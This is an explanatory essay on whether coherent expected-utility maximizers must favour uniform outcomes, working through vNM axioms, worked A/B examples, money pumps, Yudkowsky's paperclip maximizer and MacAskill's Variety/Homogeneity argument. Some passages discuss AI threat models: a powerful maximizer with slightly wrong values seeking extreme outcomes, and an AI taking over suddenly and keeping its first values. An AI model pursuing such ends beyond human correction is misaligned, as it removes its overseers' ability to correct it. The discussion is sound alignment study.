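# Whether coherent expected-utility maximizers must favor uniform outcomes

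## Utility functions, outcomes and the idea of a uniform world

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent (a person, a firm, or anything else that has preferences and acts on them) assigns a number to each possible outcome, weights the numbers by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. Many people imagine that such an agent, given enough power over the future, would find the single thing that scores best and fill the world with copies of it. Some think this follows from the theory. Others think it also requires assuming that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, and that without this assumption an agent can prefer a varied world.

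### Preferences, lotteries and utility

An agent prefers one thing to another when it ranks the first as more desirable, or more worth choosing. Agents have preferences over both guaranteed outcomes and lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For example, going out under a grey sky is a lottery with some chance of getting wet and some chance of staying dry.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through a case of this kind. A walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and the chance of rain is 0.6. Walking dry with free hands is the best result, with a utility of 10. Getting wet is the worst, at 0. Staying dry but having to carry the umbrella comes in at 5, whatever the weather does. Taking the umbrella therefore gives 5 for certain, while leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take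 it. These weighted averages are expected utilities. In general, for a lottery L,

EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o that L might lead to, p(o) is the probability of each, and u is the utility function, the rule that gives each outcome its number.

The ranking of the outcomes is not enough to determine what the walker should do. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0. The ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella now gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The choice therefore also depends on the relative distances between the utilities. To measure these, we offer the agent a lottery between the best and worst outcomes and find the chance of the best at which the agent would just as soon have the middle outcome for sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision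 Theory* (2015) credits this method to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. That chance is one half with the first set of utilities, since 5 is halfway from 0 to 10, and one third with the second. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so it is the better choice only with the second set, where 0.4 is more than the chance required.

Utility in this sense measures preference. It need not track pleasure, money or self-interest, so someone who would rather give to charity than eat well also has a utility function. Utility has no natural zero or unit, because multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 does not change which options maximize expected utility.

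Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four vNM axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then the agent has a utility function u of this kind: it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. An agent with such preferences is *coherent*. The theorem does not restrict which outcomes have high utility, since that depends on the agent's preferences.

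### What an outcome may contain

An outcome is a full description of how things turn out, including everything the agent cares about. Gustafsson (2022) includes the same requirement in his definition of a "final outcome" in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay that introduces the axioms to non-specialists, constructs an outcome by starting with a complete description of the world, past, present and future, and keeping only the information that matters to the agent's ultimate values. For example, different arrangements of the sun's atoms belong to the same outcome if the agent doesn't care about the differences between them.

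Authors differ on how much of the world's course an outcome covers. An outcome might be the state of the world at one instant, its final state when everything is over, or a whole world history, meaning everything that happens across all places and times. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assigns value only to the state at a final time. The essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* makes a related distinction between preferences over future states of the world and all other preferences. The vNM theorem works with all of these kinds of outcome, because it starts from a set of outcomes and lotteries over them and doesn't restrict what an outcome can be.

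The whole history is the natural choice of outcome for studying variety, because variety is a relation between different parts of a world and a snapshot of one part leaves it out.

### The A/B example

A *location* is any part of a world that can hold different things, such as a day, a place or a life. A *uniform outcome* is a world in which the same thing fills every location. Preferences are *separable* when the ranking of ways to fill some locations never depends on what fills the others. A utility function is *additive* when it is a sum of values, one for each location.

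In a toy example, the locations are days, and each day holds either A or B. A day of A is worth 10 and a day of B is worth 9. The agent also likes change, so each switch from one day to the next adds 5. An outcome is a whole history, written as a string of letters.

| History | Days alone | Changes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| AB | 19 | 1 | 24 |
| BA | 19 | 1 | 24 |
| BB | 18 | 0 | 18 |
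| AAA | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| AAB | 29 | 1 | 34 |
| BAA | 29 | 1 | 34 |
| ABB | 28 | 1 | 33 |
| BBA | 28 | 1 | 33 |
| ABA | 29 | 2 | 39 |
| BAB | 28 | 2 | 38 |
| BBB | 27 | 0 | 27 |

Without the bonus for change, the second column would be the utility function, and the best three-day history would be AAA, the uniform outcome made of the better thing. With the bonus, ABA is best, at 39 against 30 for AAA. Even with a bonus of only 1 per change, ABA would still score higher, at 31 against 30.

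The two-day histories show that the agent's preferences are not separable. If the second day holds B, the agent prefers A on the first day (24 against 18), but if the second day holds A, it prefers B on the first (24 against 20). Which is better on day one therefore depends on what happens on day two. The utility function is also not additive over days, and adjusting the 10 and the 9 cannot make it so. AA and BB together contain the same days as AB and BA together, with an A and a B on the first day and an A and a B on the second. An additive function would have to give the two pairs equal totals, however it scored the separate days, but the totals in the table are 38 for AA and BB and 48 for AB and BA.

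*VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on common misreadings of the theorem, points out that vNM utility measures the value of outcomes and was never meant to measure the value of items. The outcomes here are histories, so only the last column of the table is a utility function. The 10, the 9 and the 5 are numbers used to compute it, and the 10 and the 9 are not the utilities of A and B.

The example also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the agent cared only about the state of the world on the last day, AAA, ABA and BBA would all be the same outcome, and its utility function could not include a bonus for change.

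An agent with an additive utility function prefers a uniform world only if the same thing is worth most at every location. If A were worth more on odd days and B on even days, the agent would alternate between them. Whether a world is uniform also depends on how finely it is divided into locations. The sequence ABABAB is varied if each location is a single day, but uniform if each location is a two-day stretch, since every stretch is then AB. A claim that maximizers prefer uniform worlds must therefore specify what the locations are.

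### Money pumps

The best-known argument that an agent's preferences should satisfy the axioms is that an agent who violates them can be made to pay for nothing. In Gustafsson's opening example, set in a dean's office in 1955, a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because that pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because the title is better and the pay only slightly worse, and she prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate professorship for the same reason. Her preferences therefore form a cycle. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange, and after three exchanges she has her original offer and is $60 poorer.

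A candidate who knew all three offers in advance could avoid this trap. She would foresee taking the third trade, realize that the second trade therefore leads back to her old contract minus the fees, and stop at the assistant professorship. Gustafsson repairs the argument by moving the payment to the front. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship for $20 and end the trading there. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, the assistant professorship. Reasoning backwards, she sees that at the last offer she would take the assistant post over the full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, so she pays as long as she prefers the full professorship to the associate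 post by more than $20. She could have kept the same contract for free by refusing every offer. This is a money pump in the strict sense, meaning a series of trades, known in advance, by which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free.

The agent in the A/B example has no such circle in its ranking of histories. It prefers ABA to BAB, BAB to AAB, AAB to AAA and AAA to BBB. It cannot also prefer BBB to ABA, because it ranks histories by their utility and BBB has a lower utility than ABA.

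### Two ways of adding over states

The word "state" has two meanings in these discussions. In decision theory, a state is a way that chance, or anything else outside the agent's control, could turn out, such as rain or no rain. Exactly one of these states occurs. In discussions of worlds and histories, a state is the condition of the world at a particular time, so Monday's state and Tuesday's state both occur.

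Each meaning has its own sum. Expected utility adds over the ways chance may fall, weighting each by its probability. An additive utility function adds over the parts of a single world:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is whatever fills location i, and vᵢ is its value there. The first sum is what the vNM theorem delivers. The second is a claim about the inside of u, and the theorem is silent on it.

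A history that contains both A and B is easy to confuse with a lottery between them, because both can be written as AB. As a history, AB means A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and its utility is 24, including a bonus for change. As a lottery over a single day, AB means A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. Only one of them happens, so the bonus doesn't apply, and the expected utility is (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5, which is less than the 10 the agent would get from A for certain. An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so an expected-utility maximizer can never prefer a lottery to its best prize. This doesn't stop it from preferring a single outcome that contains both A and B.

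Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, traced the history of separability for gambles and for bundles of goods and showed that the mathematics is the same. A gamble is a list of prizes, one for each state, and a bundle is a list of amounts, one for each good. In both cases, the condition is that a choice between two options should not depend on the entries they share, but the reasons for believing it differ. Economists have long known that the condition can fail for bundles because goods interact. Having more right shoes makes left shoes more valuable, and having pears can make apples less valuable. Prizes in a lottery cannot interact in this way, because the agent never has two of them together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that their alternatives were mutually exclusive, "so that no possibility of complementarity and the like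 exists". Paul Samuelson had doubted the independence axiom but accepted it in 1950, after much thought about the words "mutually exclusive".

*The Early Debates*, a page on the history-of-economics site HET Website, gives the example of a customer who prefers one travel agency's ticket to Paris over another's ticket to London. Both agencies then announce a 20 per cent chance that the customer will get vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. Under the independence axiom, the customer should still prefer the Paris agency. Theatre vouchers go well with a trip to London, but nobody will ever hold both the vouchers and a ticket. If the vouchers had come on top of the ticket, the outcomes themselves would have been different ("London with theatre" against "Paris with useless vouchers"), and the axiom would have allowed switching. Some people do care about prizes they might have won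 and did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses this kind of regret, which is a different worry from the one about shoes, as a challenge to separability between the ways chance may fall.

The same goes for the days in the table. If the agent is offered a coin toss between ABA and BBB, the expected utility is (39 + 27)/2 = 33, so it should turn the toss down if it can have AAB, with a utility of 34, for certain. The calculation adds over the two ways the coin may fall, as the theory requires, and doesn't affect the bonus for change, which is already included in the 39.

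Much of the dispute about uniform worlds comes from confusing these two sums. Someone who argues that a coherent agent maximizes a sum, and must therefore fill each location with whatever scores highest there, has switched from the sum over chance to the sum over locations. There may be good reasons to add over locations too, but the fact that expected utility is a sum is not one of them. The question is whether the vNM axioms alone commit an agent to preferring a uniform outcome such as AAA, or whether that preference appears only if one also assumes that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its locations.

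## The case that maximizers repeat one best thing

People who expect a powerful maximizer to produce a uniform world often picture an agent with a simple goal and a great deal of time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, gave the example of a paperclip maximizer in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). This imaginary agent may use complicated plans but cares only about how many paperclips there are.

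### Exploring and exploiting

At the start, the agent doesn't know the best way to make paperclips. It faces a tradeoff between exploration and exploitation, because resources used to look for a better method can't be used to apply the best one known. Yudkowsky expects the agent to devote some resources to thinking about better methods and the rest to harvesting matter and making paperclips. It might harvest for a very long time before it makes any. It always uses the most efficient method it has found so far, and as further thinking yields less, it thinks less and manufactures more.

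The agent stops searching for better methods when too few days remain to make up for the production it would lose. Suppose it makes 10 paperclips a day and can give up a day's production for an even chance of finding a method that makes 11. With 100 days left, making paperclips throughout gives 1,000, while searching on the first day gives an expected 99 × 10.5 = 1,039.5, so the agent searches. With 10 days left, searching would give an expected 9 × 10.5 = 94.5 instead of 100, so it doesn't. The two options are equal with 21 days left.

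Now suppose the agent with 100 days searches and succeeds, and that another day's search would have a 1 in 50 chance of finding the next improvement, to 12 a day. That search would be worthwhile only if the agent had more than 551 days left. It has 99, so it spends all of them doing the same thing. Yudkowsky wonders whether people become more tolerant of repetition with age for a similar reason, since they have less time left to use anything new they discover.

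Yudkowsky argues that even if every rational agent has to explore, it need not get bored, because boredom is only one way of exploring, and not the most efficient. An agent can look for better methods by abstract reasoning, without trying them out, and can stop when further search is no longer worthwhile. Humans evolved boredom because it made our ancestors explore. But people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control. Philosophers would say that novelty has become a terminal value for humans, where it was once an instrumental one, wanted for what it led to.

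Intelligent aliens might never have come to value variety. *In Praise of Boredom* imagines a civilization in which everyone plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, over and over, while unconscious machines look for a better game. The aliens are making no mistake by their own standards, because they enjoy the game and have no preference against repeating it.

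### A mind that lacks only boredom

Eleven days later, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky used the same argument to support the broader claim that a future not shaped by human values in detail would contain almost nothing worthwhile. He gave the example of a mind with nearly all of human morality but no dislike of repetition, which would make the future dull by spending the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience".

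Yudkowsky also considers the objection that boredom must be universal because minds without it would fail to thrive and die out. On his account of exploration, an agent that searches exactly as much as is worthwhile would gain nothing from disliking repetition. He concludes that "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would explore only a little and then spend most of their time on the best option they find.

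This claim is about which goals are common, so it allows for some maximizers that value novelty. Calling them a small minority requires a way of counting possible utility functions, which Yudkowsky does not give. He expects few of them because a taste for novelty needs a cause. In humans the cause was the particular history of the species, and a mind with a different origin would have the taste only if something else had produced it.

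Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubted that things would go so badly. *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) points out that the usual examples leave out an entire value, such as boredom or consciousness, which is like describing a face without mentioning nostrils. Grace argued that a hundred people working for a hundred years could probably describe a good future much better than that. So could a machine-learning system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples, just as such systems learn faces far better than anyone can describe them. The result would not match human values exactly, but people might still recognize it as a "wondrous utopia", if not the best one possible. Grace also questioned whether an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first set of values forever. If it didn't, people could correct the errors as they appeared.

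Grace's reply concerns how likely anyone is to build a mind with no taste for novelty, and doesn't dispute what such a mind would do. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agreed with her that these are rather specific errors, but sketched a more general reason to worry about small errors. Two utility functions may agree closely about ordinary outcomes and disagree about extreme ones, and a powerful maximizer seeks out the extreme ones. A utility function could even include novelty and still get it wrong, for instance by counting a slight change of colour in a video game as something new. Carlsmith added that the argument is not airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

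He also pointed out that a fair number of people, including friends of his, hold values on which repeating the best thing forever is fine, so they would consider a uniform future a success.

### Variety and Homogeneity

*The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, argues that theories based only on how well lives go lead to a uniform world, even without a goal as strange as making paperclips. MacAskill calls this result the monoculture problem. The theories belong to population axiology, the part of ethics that ranks worlds that may contain different people and different numbers of them.

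MacAskill compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of individuals lead very good lives that differ greatly from one another in physical form, personality, interests and accomplishments. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of individuals, but each is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety, with the same life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is intuitively better, but two widely accepted principles imply that Homogeneity is better.

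According to the *Pareto* principle, if two worlds contain the same individuals, and some of them are better off in the first and none are worse off, the first world is better.

*Anonymity*: two worlds are equally good if, for every level of welfare, as many individuals have it in one as in the other.

(MacAskill states both for "value-bearers", meaning anything that can have a level of welfare, such as a life or a single experience.)

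The proof uses an intermediate world, Variety*, which contains all the different lives in Variety, but with each raised to the welfare of the best. Three lives are enough to show how the proof works.

| World | Lives and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | painter 8, sailor 9, mathematician 10 | 27 | 9 |
| Variety* | painter 10, sailor 10, mathematician 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Homogeneity | three copies of the mathematician, 10 each | 30 | 10 |

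The painter and the sailor are better off in Variety* than in Variety, and the mathematician is no worse off, so Variety* is better by Pareto. Variety* and Homogeneity each contain three lives at 10, so they are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore also better than Variety.

The step from Variety* to Homogeneity removes all the variety. It replaces the painter and the sailor with two more mathematicians, and under Anonymity this is no loss because the welfare levels haven't changed. Anyone who accepts the rest of the proof but prefers Variety must therefore reject Anonymity. That isn't enough if the same three people could live in either world. Pareto alone would then favour Homogeneity, because two people would be better off as copies of the mathematician and nobody would be worse off. In reply to comments on the draft, MacAskill credits Elliott Thornley with an objection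 of this kind, that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone's life worse and nobody's better.

Theories that otherwise differ widely rank Homogeneity above Variety. Homogeneity has higher total welfare and higher average welfare. Critical-level theories, which subtract a fixed amount from each life's welfare before adding, give the same ranking because the two worlds contain equally many lives. Egalitarians have a further reason to prefer Homogeneity, because everyone in it is equally well off. Forethought's draft traces the agreement to formal welfarism, the view that the ranking of worlds depends only on facts about welfare levels. A formal welfarist may decline to compare the two worlds, but cannot treat Variety's diversity as a reason to rank it higher.

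The comparison assumes that the copies are as well off as the original, which a reader of Forethought's summary of the draft doubted. The best-off person in Variety presumably has friends. Those friends don't exist in Homogeneity, so the copies' friendships would have to be illusions. If the copies knew the truth, they would be living in a duller world, with nobody different to meet. On theories that count real relationships as part of welfare, the copies might be worse off than the people of Variety.

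This objection works against copying one person, but another reader commenting on MacAskill's replies noted that a maximizer could copy a larger unit instead. If good lives need communities of different people, it could repeat the best community or an improved version of the whole Earth. The reader found this outcome much less troubling than a universe of identical people. Such a world would be uniform if we counted each community as a location, but varied if we counted each person as one.

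MacAskill reports that a number of his readers accept the conclusion and think Homogeneity is the best possible future. They can explain the contrary intuition in at least two ways, both described in his draft. Variety usually helps people learn and discover better ways to live, so we may have mistakenly come to value it for its own sake. It is also a sensible hedge for anyone unsure what is valuable, because a diverse future is more likely to contain at least some of what is. Neither reason would apply to a civilization that already knew which life was best.

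### A fixed budget

Human societies have never had to choose between worlds as different as Variety and Homogeneity, and uniformity enforced by institutions has tended to make people worse off. Forethought's draft argues that digital minds could change this. If minds can run on computers, a civilization could search for the design that produces the most welfare from given resources, then run enormous numbers of perfect copies. Some people call the result "tiling the universe with hedonium", where hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

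Suppose a civilization has 60 units of resources and can create two kinds of life. A contented life has a welfare of 10 and takes 2 units to create, while an adventurous life has a welfare of 12 and takes 3.

| Spending | Contented lives | Adventurous lives | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on contented lives | 30 | 0 | 300 |
| Half on each | 15 | 10 | 270 |
| All on adventurous lives | 0 | 20 | 240 |

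The adventurous life is better for the person who lives it, but it gives 4 units of welfare per unit of resources, while the contented life gives 5. Moving 6 units of resources from contented to adventurous lives replaces three contented lives, worth 30 in total, with two adventurous lives, worth 24. Each such move loses 6 units of welfare, no matter how many contented lives already exist, so the best plan is to create no adventurous lives.

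In general, if a life of kind i has welfare wᵢ and costs cᵢ, and rᵢ is the amount spent on that kind, total welfare is

W = Σ (wᵢ / cᵢ) · rᵢ,

where the sum runs over the kinds of life. With a fixed budget, W is highest when everything goes to the kind with the highest ratio of welfare to cost. A mixture can do equally well only if two kinds tie for the highest ratio.

This result depends on linear returns, meaning that the thirtieth contented life must add as much value as the first and take the same resources to create. Suppose instead that the first 15 contented lives take 2 units each and any further ones take 3, perhaps because some material runs short. Using everything on contented lives now produces only 25 of them, with a total welfare of 250. Making 15 contented lives and 10 adventurous ones still gives 270, so the mixture is better, even though the civilization places no value on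 variety. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, applied increasing resource requirements to the hedonium scenario. If creating experiences takes more and more resources at the margin, robots that maximize total pleasure would not fully optimize each planet, and would produce a mix of mediocre experiences. With limited time they would generally come closer to the optimum, because the gains from spreading further through space diminish.

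### Where the uniformity comes from

The proof about Variety and Homogeneity compares worlds that are certain, so it doesn't use independence or continuity, the vNM axioms on lotteries. It does use transitivity, another vNM axiom, to connect the rankings of the three worlds. But transitivity alone doesn't determine which of them is better. The preference for Homogeneity comes from the assumption that only welfare levels count.

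The proof also works without an additive utility function. Suppose an egalitarian scores a world by its total welfare minus the gap between its best and worst lives. This score isn't a sum of values for each life, because the gap depends on all the lives together. The egalitarian still scores Homogeneity at 30 and Variety at 27 − 2 = 25, so giving up additivity is not enough to make an agent prefer variety. The agent also has to care about what the lives are like and how they differ, not only about their welfare levels. MacAskill's own proposal, the Saturation View, does this by giving near-duplicates less and less value, and according to Forethought's draft, it keeps the standard axioms of expected utility theory.

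Yudkowsky's argument involves an expected-utility maximizer, which weighs the chance of finding a better method against what it would give up by looking. That calculation explains when the agent stops exploring, but what it does afterwards depends on its goal. *In Praise of Boredom* states the condition explicitly: if the agent has no inherent preference for novelty, exploring usually has less expected value than using the best known policy. The agent in the A/B example, with three days left and little chance of finding anything better than A, would also stop exploring. It would then choose ABA over AAA because it likes change, even though it has nothing left to learn from B.

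## The case that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave variety open

The agent in the A/B example likes change and prefers ABA to AAA. The vNM axioms allow this because they constrain how an agent ranks lotteries and do not refer to days, places or any other part of an outcome.

### The four axioms

L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent between them. The lottery pL + (1 − p)M leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise. L and M may themselves be lotteries, in which case only the overall chances of the outcomes count. For example, a fair coin toss that gives ABA on heads and a second toss between ABA and BBB on tails is the same lottery as a 75% chance of ABA and a 25% chance of BBB. *Why you must maximize expected utility* points out that treating the two as the same is a substantial assumption, although most presentations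 build it into the definitions rather than list it as an axiom.

Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give the axioms in essentially this form:

*Completeness* requires that, for all lotteries L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. Given any two lotteries, the agent must either prefer one or be indifferent between them.

*Transitivity* requires that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. An agent that likes ABA at least as much as AAB, and AAB at least as much as AAA, also likes ABA at least as much as AAA.

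Under the *continuity* axiom, if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. That is, there is a probability p such that pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.

*Independence* is the condition that, for all lotteries L, M and N and every probability p less than 1, L ≽ M if and only if (1 − p)L + pN ≽ (1 − p)M + pN. Mixing the same chance of N into both L and M does not change which is better.

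Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh explain independence with a coin that has already landed but is still covered. The agent chooses L or M, and gets its choice if the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, the agent gets N whatever it chose. An agent that prefers L to M therefore has a reason to choose L and no reason to choose M.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms. Fishburn and Wakker explain that it was implicit in the original framework, which applied probabilities to whole classes of equally good lotteries, so replacing a lottery with an equally good one could never make a difference. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit versions of the axiom in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud explained the omission in 1952. Critics of expected utility theory reject independence more often than any other axiom.

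The continuity axiom can seem less plausible when one of the outcomes is terrible. It implies that someone who prefers $50 to $40 must also prefer $50 with some tiny chance of dying today to a certain $40. *Why you must maximize expected utility* replies that people accept such a risk whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10.

An agent that put variety before everything else would violate continuity. Suppose it cares first about the chance of getting a history with both A and B, and uses the number of A days only to break ties. It then prefers AAB to ABB, and ABB to AAA. But no lottery between AAB and AAA is exactly as good as ABB. Any chance of AAA, however small, makes the lottery worse than ABB, and without that chance the agent gets AAB, which is better. The same essay questions whether a consistent aim requires continuity. It shows that, with finitely many outcomes, an agent that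 satisfies the other axioms still maximizes expected utility with respect to whatever matters most to it. Here the utility function would be 1 for every varied history and 0 for AAA and BBB.

### Building the utility scale

According to the vNM theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

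This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that if u represents the agent's preferences in this way, so does a·u + b for any numbers a > 0 and b, and no other function does.

The usual proof constructs u from the agent's choices. Suppose we don't know the utilities of the eight three-day histories and can only offer the agent lotteries. It likes ABA best and BBB least, so we set u(ABA) = 1 and u(BBB) = 0. We then offer it a choice between AAA for certain and a lottery that gives ABA with probability p and BBB otherwise. It takes the lottery when p is 50% and AAA when p is 10%. By continuity, it is indifferent at some value of p. For this agent that value is 25%, so we set u(AAA) = 0.25.

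Only one value of p can work, because independence makes a larger chance of ABA better. For example, one lottery might give a 40% chance of ABA and another a 25% chance, with BBB otherwise. The lotteries share a 25% chance of ABA and a 60% chance of BBB. They differ only in the remaining 15%, which goes to ABA in the first and to BBB in the second. Since the agent prefers ABA to BBB, it prefers the first lottery.

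Repeating the procedure for the other histories gives the whole scale:

| History | Utility in the A/B example | Equally good chance of ABA (otherwise BBB) |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | 39 | 1 |
| BAB | 38 | 11/12 |
| AAB, BAA | 34 | 7/12 |
| ABB, BBA | 33 | 1/2 |
| AAA | 30 | 1/4 |
| BBB | 27 | 0 |

The next step is to show that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of these numbers. Take a coin toss between AAB and AAA. AAB is exactly as good as a 7/12 chance of ABA, and AAA is exactly as good as a 1/4 chance. By independence, we can replace each prize with its equivalent without making the toss better or worse. The only final outcomes are now ABA and BBB, and the overall chance of ABA is

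1/2 × 7/12 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/12.

This is also the expected value of u for the original toss. ABB for certain is as good as a 1/2 chance of ABA, so the agent prefers ABB to the toss. Every lottery over the eight histories reduces in this way to a single chance of ABA, equal to the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a larger chance of ABA, so it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

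We chose 0 and 1 arbitrarily as the ends of the scale. If we had set AAA at 1 and BBB at 0, ABA would be at 4, because a 1/4 chance of it is as good as AAA. The utilities in the A/B example are the numbers in the last column multiplied by 12, plus 27. In all three versions, the gap between ABA and AAA is three times the gap between AAA and BBB. Squaring the numbers in the last column would keep the histories in the same order but change the agent's preferences between lotteries. AAA would drop to 1/16, and the agent would give it up for a 10% chance of ABA, a trade it actually turns down.

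*Why you must maximize expected utility* explains that vNM utilities represent which tradeoffs between lotteries an agent is willing to make, and not necessarily how good each outcome is. So a utility of 0.25 for AAA does not mean that AAA is a quarter as good as ABA.

### Any ranking of histories can be coherent

The proof does not depend on what happens during the three days. It would work just as well if the eight histories were eight sealed boxes, as long as the agent had the same preferences between lotteries over them. Abramowitz (2025) notes in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* that the outcomes of lotteries "can be anything", and that von Neumann and Morgenstern left open which preferences an agent should have.

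The theorem also works in the other direction. Write any eight numbers next to the eight histories, and imagine an agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of those numbers. Its preferences are complete and transitive because the expected values are numbers, and we can put any numbers in order. They satisfy continuity because the expected value of a mixture of L and N moves smoothly from N's value to L's as p rises from 0 to 1, and so passes through every value in between. For independence, compare the expected utilities of the two mixtures:

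(1 − p)·EU(L) + p·EU(N) and (1 − p)·EU(M) + p·EU(N).

The last term is the same in both, so L's mixture is better exactly when L is better than M. The agent is therefore coherent whichever eight numbers we choose.

A coherent agent could therefore have any ranking of world histories. There are 40,320 ways to rank eight histories without ties. A varied history comes first in three quarters of them, because six of the eight histories contain both A and B. With ten days there are 1,024 histories, only two of them uniform, so a uniform history comes first in 1 ranking out of 512. We can't infer from these figures what real maximizers are likely to want, because some rankings may be more common than others.

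Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh make the same point about agents that act in a series of steps. Their outcomes are trajectories, which record every state the agent passes through and every action it takes. They observe that the vNM axioms alone allow any ordering of trajectories. In their example, two routes lead to the same state, and from there the agent can go on to either of two other states. Which of these it prefers may depend on the route it took.

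The agent in the A/B example has preferences of this kind. After AA it would rather have B on the third day (34 against 30), but after AB it would rather have A (39 against 33), so it must remember what has already happened to choose well. In general, according to Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh, the best action for such an agent may depend on its entire past. This dependence makes decisions more complicated, but it does not violate any of the four axioms.

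Once we have fixed the outcomes, the axioms exclude some preferences, including one that may appeal to people who value variety. This addresses some people's worry that the axioms are so permissive that any behaviour at all fits some utility function.

### No lottery is better than its best prize

Expected utility is linear in probability, so moving one percentage point of probability from one given outcome to another always changes it by the same amount. In lotteries over BBB, AAA and ABA, on the scale from 0 to 1, moving a point from AAA to ABA raises expected utility by 0.0075, and moving a point from AAA to BBB lowers it by 0.0025. One extra point of ABA therefore makes up for three extra points of BBB, however likely each outcome already is. HET Website illustrates this with a triangle devised by Marschak, in which every point is a lottery over three outcomes. Lines joining equally good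 lotteries are straight and parallel, and they would have to bend if the agent valued a spread of chances for its own sake.

The independence axiom implies that a lottery is never better than the best outcome it might lead to. Suppose the agent likes x at least as much as y, and compare a coin toss between x and y with getting x for certain, which is the same as a coin toss that gives x either way. The two tosses differ only on one side of the coin, where the first gives y and the second gives x, so x for certain is at least as good. If a lottery has more than two prizes, we can replace them with the best one in the same way, one at a time, and no replacement makes the lottery worse.

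An agent that loves variety within a world therefore has no reason to toss a coin between ABA and BAB. The toss has an expected utility of (39 + 38)/2 = 38.5, so the agent should choose ABA, at 39. AAB and BAA have a utility of 34 each, and so does a toss between them, so the agent may toss but gains nothing from it.

The agent might still want both ABA and BAB, one after the other. Over six days, ABA followed by BAB gives ABABAB, which has a utility of 57 for the days and 25 for the five changes, or 82 in total. Suppose the agent begins with ABA and tosses a coin to decide whether the next three days will be ABA or BAB. ABAABA has a utility of 58 for the days and 20 for the four changes, or 78 in total, so the toss has an expected utility of (78 + 82)/2 = 80, which is less than the 82 the agent gets by planning on BAB.

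Some people think it can be reasonable to prefer a lottery to each of its prizes. *Why you must maximize expected utility* discusses a parent who can give an old car to only one of two children. The parent is indifferent about which child gets it but would much rather toss a coin than choose. If the only outcomes are "the younger child gets the car" and "the older child gets the car", this preference violates independence, which implies that the toss is no better than either outcome.

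In one of the essay's examples, the parent lets the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher say which of them had been better behaved, and each answer is equally likely. A parent who would be less happy with this than with a coin toss doesn't value the 50% chances as such. The parent presumably wants the decision to be fair, and fairness is part of what happens. "I tossed a coin and my younger child got the car" is then a different outcome from "I decided to give my younger child the car", and it can have a higher utility. A reader of the essay contrasted this with a parent collecting shells on a beach, who has room for one more and finds two equally good ones. There is nobody to be fair to, so the parent has no reason to toss a coin.

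The same applies to an agent that enjoys surprises. It can prefer a history in which it spends Monday wondering what Tuesday will bring, if the wondering is part of the history and adds to its utility. It still cannot prefer a lottery to the best history the lottery could produce.

### Why prizes cannot complement one another

Independence excludes a preference for mixing outcomes by chance, but it allows a preference for mixing A and B within an outcome. Paul Samuelson's defence of the axiom explains the difference. Fishburn and Wakker report that the statistician Leonard Savage first persuaded Samuelson to accept independence with an argument about betting, and that Samuelson then found an argument he considered more convincing.

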